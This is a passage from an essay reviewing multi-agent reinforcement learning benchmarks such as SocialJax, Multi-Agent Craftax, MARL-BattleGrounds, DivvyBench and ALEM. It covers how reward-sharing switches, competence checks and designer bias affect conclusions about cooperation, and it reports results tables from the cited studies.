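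That is a good answer for a researcher who plans to use one of those algorithms, but it does not justify every conclusion about the games. If a policy without memory achieves the best possible score, the game does not require memory, whatever the algorithm. If it only ties with a policy that has memory, the game may still require memory, because both policies may be playing badly. In *Hanabi*, memory brought no significant gain, which the audit attributes to the algorithms' failure to use it well. In one *Overcooked* layout, agents with memory scored 220 points lower than those without. An agent can always ignore its memory, so the training must have been at fault.

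For some games, researchers can tell from the rules alone whether winning requires cooperation. Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Certifying cooperation*, used a grid world in which agents must reach exits without entering laser beams. An agent of the same colour as a beam can safely block it so that others can pass. The researchers translated the rules into logical formulas to check whether a layout could be won within a set number of steps without such help. If it could not, every win within that limit requires cooperation, regardless of how the agents learn.

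They then trained agents with five algorithms and tested them on new layouts. Whole teams succeeded up to 79% of the time where cooperation was optional, but at most 0.4% of the time where it was necessary. Even where it was necessary, up to 29% of individual agents reached an exit on average. A reward for each exit would therefore have made these teams look partly cooperative, even though they almost never completed the task together.

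The method requires exact rules that are simple enough for a logic solver. That is realistic for a small grid, but much harder for an Atari cartridge, where the rules are embedded in machine code and a match lasts thousands of frames.

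## Test games built for the purpose

For some questions, an Atari game is the wrong choice even if it passes every pilot test. The multiplayer collection cannot support studies that need players with different information, more than four players or a message channel. It is also a poor choice for studying unfamiliar partners. A researcher can pair agents from separate *Pong* runs but has to train every partner first, and partners in cooperative *Pong* have little to disagree about. Studies that need a dilemma built into the rules are better served by a game about a shared resource, where the dilemma comes from how the resource grows back. *Pong* becomes a dilemma only at certain values of ρ.

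*Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Hady and colleagues, 2025) lists similar assumptions often built into algorithms, including a fixed number of agents, shared rewards and familiar partners. It also warns that a benchmark can be varied without being informative. Researchers need to control a change in conditions to learn from it.

Four recent projects cover most of these needs. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains nine social dilemmas, most of them from an older collection called Melting Pot. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) adapts a single-player survival game for several agents. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and colleagues, 2026) is a battle between two teams. DivvyBench, which Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Theory of Scene*, tests whether language models can divide or share a set of targets.

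In all four, every player acts in the same step, so they meet the first criterion. They differ much more on the other two:

| Game | Players | Can a single agent learn it? | What the researcher can switch | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocialJax | 2–7 by default | In part, since some tasks need a partner | The weight each agent gives to the others' rewards | 1 billion steps of *Coins* in under 3 hours |
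| Multi-Agent Craftax | Any number, or 3 in the cooperative version | Only the early stages so far | Individual or shared rewards | 250 million steps in under an hour |
| MARL-BattleGrounds | 1–5 per team | It needs an opponent, but scripted ones exist | Extra training rewards, on top of a zero-sum result | 250 million steps in about 4 hours |
| DivvyBench | 2 in the main tests | Yes, for targets that one agent can take | The rule for taking a target, not the reward | At most 20 model calls per episode |

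The first three speeds are each for training on a single GPU, but the GPUs and games differ, so the speeds are only a rough guide. For a study of communication alone, the particle games from the pilot tests may be enough. SMACv2 has hidden information, but its enemies are scripted, so it can't be used to study competition between two learning teams.

### SocialJax and Melting Pot

*Clean Up* is SocialJax's version of the river-cleaning game *Cleanup*. It has seven agents, and each sees only an 11 × 11 window of the map. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects and no reward for cleaning.

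Guo and colleagues check that their games really are dilemmas. Let R_c(l) and R_d(l) be the average rewards of cooperators and defectors when *l* of the *N* players cooperate. A game qualifies if

- universal cooperation pays more than universal defection: R_c(N) > R_d(0)
- cooperating with cooperators pays more than cooperating with defectors
- defecting pays more than cooperating when few others cooperate ("fear"), when many do ("greed"), or both.

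They use agents trained on a common reward as the cooperators and agents trained on individual rewards as the defectors. They then mix the two kinds in different proportions and compare their average rewards over 30 episodes.

In *Clean Up*, the motive to defect is greed. At least three agents have to clean before apples grow, but once enough are cleaning, another agent earns more by collecting apples. In *Harvest: Open*, the motive is fear. Apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby, so a single defector can permanently destroy a patch by taking its last apple, and restraint benefits an agent only if everyone else shows it too. The comparison with agents trained on a common reward is worth copying, but it depends on the training. If those agents had learned badly, the result would reflect their lack of skill rather than the structure of the game.

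The reward switch extends the two-player weighted average to *n* players. Each agent keeps a share *s* of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so it receives

uᵢ = s·rᵢ + [(1 − s)/(n − 1)] · (sum of the other players' rewards).

The sharing ratio is the weight on another player's reward divided by the weight on the agent's own. It runs from 0 (individual rewards) to 1 (a common reward). In seven-player *Clean Up*, a ratio of 0.5 puts a weight of 1/4 on the agent's own reward and 1/8 on each of the other six. These are the average returns after training with independent PPO:

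| Game | Ratio 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coins* | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| *Harvest: Open* | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| *Clean Up* | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| *Coop Mining* | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| *Gift Refinement* | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

In most of these games, more sharing helped or at least did no harm. In *Clean Up*, however, a common reward did worse than any of the mixtures. Guo and colleagues suggest that an agent with a common reward has trouble working out which of its actions earned anything, and can also rely on the others to do the work. The results at 0.5 and 0.75 varied a lot between runs (standard deviations of 340 and 410), so the exact peak is uncertain. Even so, a researcher who trained agents only at the two extremes would wrongly conclude that a common reward is best for the group.

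SocialJax also measures behaviour separately from reward. In the *Harvest* games, it counts the apples left on the map as a sign of restraint. But this measure stayed high even when some agents trained to be altruistic left so many apples for others that hardly anyone ate. *Pong* has the same problem, since agents that refuse to serve look cooperative.

Melting Pot is much slower than SocialJax. Extrapolating from short runs, Guo and colleagues estimate that a billion steps of *Coins* would take about 150 hours with one common training library and 1,300 with another. Melting Pot is probably slower partly because its agents receive images, while SocialJax agents receive a grid of symbols. Melting Pot is still the better choice for studying unfamiliar partners, because it evaluates trained agents in scenarios with new partners.

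### Multi-Agent Craftax

Craftax is a single-player game in which an agent explores nine levels, gathers resources, crafts tools and fights monsters. The agent receives a reward the first time it completes each achievement in an episode. Al Omari and colleagues made two multi-agent versions. Craftax-MA only adds players, while Craftax-Coop gives three players different jobs. Only the Miner can make pickaxes, only the Forager can gather food and water, and the Warrior does the most damage.

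Craftax clearly failed the competence criterion in 2025. People can finish the game alone, but the best learning agent averaged 18% of the maximum reward. In Craftax-MA, MAPPO stayed below 15% however many agents played.

Such low scores make the reward switch hard to interpret. The average reward fell as the researchers added agents, and it fell further with shared rewards than with individual ones. Al Omari and colleagues attribute this to noise, since an agent that receives everyone's rewards cannot easily tell which ones it caused. A researcher who used reward to measure cooperation might conclude that shared rewards make agents cooperate less. With individual rewards, the game is not fully competitive, because players compete for food and stone but earn nothing directly from another player's loss.

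In Craftax-Coop, agents trained with MAPPO traded more than those trained with the two other algorithms, and their Warriors more often made stone swords, which require stone from the Miner. Yet MAPPO finished with the lowest reward. Most agents died of hunger or thirst. When the researchers added a reward of 0.1 for each unit of food or water gained and subtracted 0.1 for each unit lost, performance improved noticeably. Training five times longer, for 5 billion steps, added only about 2 percentage points.

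Craftax is good for testing whether an algorithm can learn a long task with delayed consequences. I would not use it to study incentives until agents can at least keep themselves alive.

### MARL-BattleGrounds

In MARL-BattleGrounds, each team has one to five fighters and scores points for kills. The first team to reach 20 points with a lead wins, and a game with no winner after 300 time steps is a draw. The fighters belong to five classes with different strengths; the Priest, for example, can heal but cannot attack. Obstacles block the agents' view, and teammates can send messages that arrive one step later.

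The winners get +1, the losers get −1, and both teams get 0 for a draw. The *Pong* switch would work badly here because if both teams lost 1 whenever either won, they would do best by staying apart until time ran out. Switching rewards within a team would be more useful. Hawili and colleagues add small training rewards for kills, damage and useful healing, and researchers can supply their own. Researchers could reward each agent for its own kills in one version and share the reward across the team in another.

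Three scripted opponents take the place of a single-player test, and results against them depend heavily on the length of training. After 40 million steps, the strongest method, an independent PPO with memory, lost to all three. After 250 million, it won 579 of 600 games against them. A researcher who had stopped at 40 million steps could easily have mistaken a lack of training for an inability to work as a team.

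The main result is that a team usually does worse with an unfamiliar partner. Hawili and colleagues replaced one fighter in the winning team with a fighter of the same class that had trained with a different algorithm. Of 25 such replacements, 24 worsened the team's result, by 0.8 to 7.2 points per game. The losses were larger when the new fighter stood farther from its teammates, and the other four did not change their positions to compensate. Each algorithm supplied only one trained policy, so the result is stronger evidence that unfamiliar partners hurt a team than it is for any ranking of the algorithms as partners.

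The game also includes eight puzzles in which a nearly beaten team can still win within 5 to 10 steps. None of the nine systems in the first tournament solved any of them. Together, the systems won 23 of 18,432 attempts, which is no better than random play. Researchers should check that the game is available before planning a study, because Hawili and colleagues intend to release the code only when a venue accepts their paper.

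### DivvyBench

DivvyBench removes almost everything except the choice of a target. In the main tests, two copies of a language model have ten steps to take eight targets. They choose at the same time and cannot exchange messages. A "competitive" target requires exactly one agent to choose it, so if both do, neither gets it. A "cooperative" target requires both agents to choose it in the same step. A mixed episode contains both kinds.

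These labels do not match the usual ones. The team succeeds only if it takes every target, so the agents share a goal in all three settings. The switch changes only the rule for taking a target. DivvyBench therefore tests whether agents can split up or meet as needed, not how they respond to opposed rewards. A researcher could add a conflict of interest by rewarding each agent only for the targets it takes.

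Identical agents have trouble splitting up for a mathematical reason. If both choose among *K* targets with the same probabilities pₖ, they collide with probability Σpₖ², which is at least 1/K. Two agents could clear eight competitive targets in four steps, but their chance of doing so without a collision is at most

7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 27%.

They can recover from a few collisions because they have six steps to spare. With cooperative targets, they need at least eight steps and have only two to spare, so the success rates in the two settings are not directly comparable.

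Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of prompting the same model, with 150 episodes per setting. In the table, "theory of mind" means that each agent predicts the other's choice and responds to it. In "theory of scene", their own method, each agent works out from the scene how to divide the work, then takes the part that fits its label, Leader or Follower.

| Prompt | Competitive | Cooperative | Mixed |
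|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% |
| Theory of mind | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% |
| Theory of scene | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% |

Without random sampling, theory of scene succeeded in all competitive episodes when one agent was labeled the Leader and the other the Follower, but in only 0.7% when both agents had the same description.

DivvyBench satisfies the competence criterion better than the other three games. One agent could take all eight competitive targets in eight steps if the other stayed out of the way. Failures in that setting therefore come from poor coordination, not from the difficulty of the task.

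### Designer bias against experimental control

Commercial games have an advantage over all purpose-built ones because their designers knew nothing about the experiment and so could not tailor the game to it. Castro makes this argument for Atari.

Lee, Oh and Lee (2026), in *TABX*, argue against fixed scenarios because they tie results to particular conditions, and researchers who want to vary those conditions have to maintain several incompatible programs. TABX, their battle simulator, lets a researcher change the units, the terrain, the opponents' skill and the physics without rewriting any code. To design a scenario, they pick a problem, then arrange units and terrain to isolate it. They describe one scenario, in which bushes hide the enemies at the start, as "intended to demonstrate the necessity of global information".

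This gives good experimental control, but the designers also decide what the scenario should show before they run it. Someone who wants to prove that agents benefit from global information during training could keep adding bushes until they do. Lee and colleagues do not seem to have gone that far, since independent PPO, which lacks this information, beat MAPPO, which has it, in three of their eight scenarios.

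*Coop Mining*, a game in SocialJax, is a subtler example. An agent can mine iron alone for a reward of 1, while gold needs two to four agents and gives each of them 8. Guo and colleagues chose how often each ore appears so that the game would be a dilemma. If gold were very rare, ignoring it would barely reduce the group's reward, and if iron were very rare, agents would have little reason to work alone. The finding that selfish agents earn less therefore depends partly on these two frequencies, and it would be more convincing if it held over a range of them.

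The risk is greatest when the same team introduces a game and a method for winning it, as Yuan and colleagues did with DivvyBench and their method, theory of scene. Averaged over DivvyBench's three settings, theory of scene succeeded in 99.6% of episodes and its best rival in 71.1%. But the team also tested it on two games by other researchers. In GovSim, where five agents share a resource that can collapse, it clearly beat every rival on average. In *Overcooked*, its average score was only about 12% above the best rival's, and a rival did better on two of the six levels. The method seems useful, but its advantage may be smaller in other games than in DivvyBench.

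Hawili and colleagues use other safeguards. They keep ten maps out of training and draw the random seed for a new entrant's tournament games only after that entrant has finished training. These measures stop entrants from tailoring their agents to the test, but the designers could still tailor the game. A related problem in their evaluation is that the human expert who beat the strongest learned team in all three games had also designed the game and could think for as long as they liked before each move.

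A rewritten commercial game is a possible compromise. In JAXtari, for example, a researcher can change one rule and keep the rest of the original design. When that is not possible, I would isolate the effect in a purpose-built game and then look for it in a game that somebody else designed.

### Competence in pretrained language models

The competence criterion was written for DQN, which started training with no information about the game. A language model's training data may include the game's manual, strategy guides and published experiments. A good single-player score may then come from memorized material and disappear when the rules change.

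Prior knowledge also affects what counts as emergent behaviour. The *Pong* agents learned from their rewards alone to pass the ball straight, but a language model that cooperates in a game built on the prisoner's dilemma may simply have recognised the dilemma. Switching the reward also works differently, because a model that does not train in the game can respond only to a description of the reward. The researcher is therefore testing a change of instructions.

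Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) address part of this problem in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* with ALEM, a game based on Craftax-Coop. In each episode, the game randomly chooses which rocks, monsters and building sites require teamwork. Agents may have to act on a target in the same step, or one agent may have a short time to finish what another has started. A difficulty setting tightens these requirements without changing the map or the number of opportunities for teamwork.

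ALEM reports two scores. The base score covers ordinary Craftax achievements, worth up to 217 points, and the coordination score covers achievements that require teamwork, worth up to 159. These are the results on the hardest setting for teams of three, as percentages of the maximum:

| Team | Base | Coordination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% | 8.6% |
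| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9% | 9.5% | 7.4% |
| Agents trained for 1 billion steps | 13.6% | 17.6% | 15.3% |

GPT-5.4 had a higher total score than the much smaller Gemma model, but less than half of Gemma's coordination score. The total alone would not show this difference. Labs have since released stronger models, so the percentages will soon be out of date, but there will still be the same reason to report the scores separately.

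Removing the message channel cut Gemini's coordination score from 17.5% to 5.3% but its base score only from 13.8% to 11.6%, which supports the distinction between the two. The scores also diverged in teams of different models. All six mixed teams coordinated worse than the average of their members' single-model teams, by 3.3 percentage points on average, although five had higher base scores.

The base score, however, reflects both individual skill and how well the team divides its work. Each agent has a specialty, and on the hardest setting an agent that attempts another's specialty succeeds only 10% of the time, so a team that divides its work badly also loses base points. Running the same model alone is a cleaner test of individual skill.

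Tessera and colleagues tested how well a model could do with knowledge of Craftax alone by varying the information they gave it. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.7% on coordination with the full Craftax rules, and 8.8% when it also received ALEM's teamwork rules and hints about particular targets during play. Knowing Craftax is not enough for the coordination tasks. But because the model had the Craftax rules in both cases, the comparison does not show how much what it had learned about Craftax in training raised its base score.

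A model can also follow the rules without playing well. Hawili and colleagues had a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, play MARL-BattleGrounds with its reasoning switched off and no memory of earlier turns. Its replies were legal moves 99.97% of the time, but it won none of its 90 games against the tournament systems.

For a language model, the competence check should therefore have three parts:

1. Give every model the complete rules, so that a difference in scores is less likely to come from what each one has read.
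2. Test each model alone on the tasks that need no partner, and record how well it plays as well as whether its moves are legal.
3. Rename the objects or change a rule, explain the change, and test again. If the score collapses, the model was probably relying on what it remembered about the original game.
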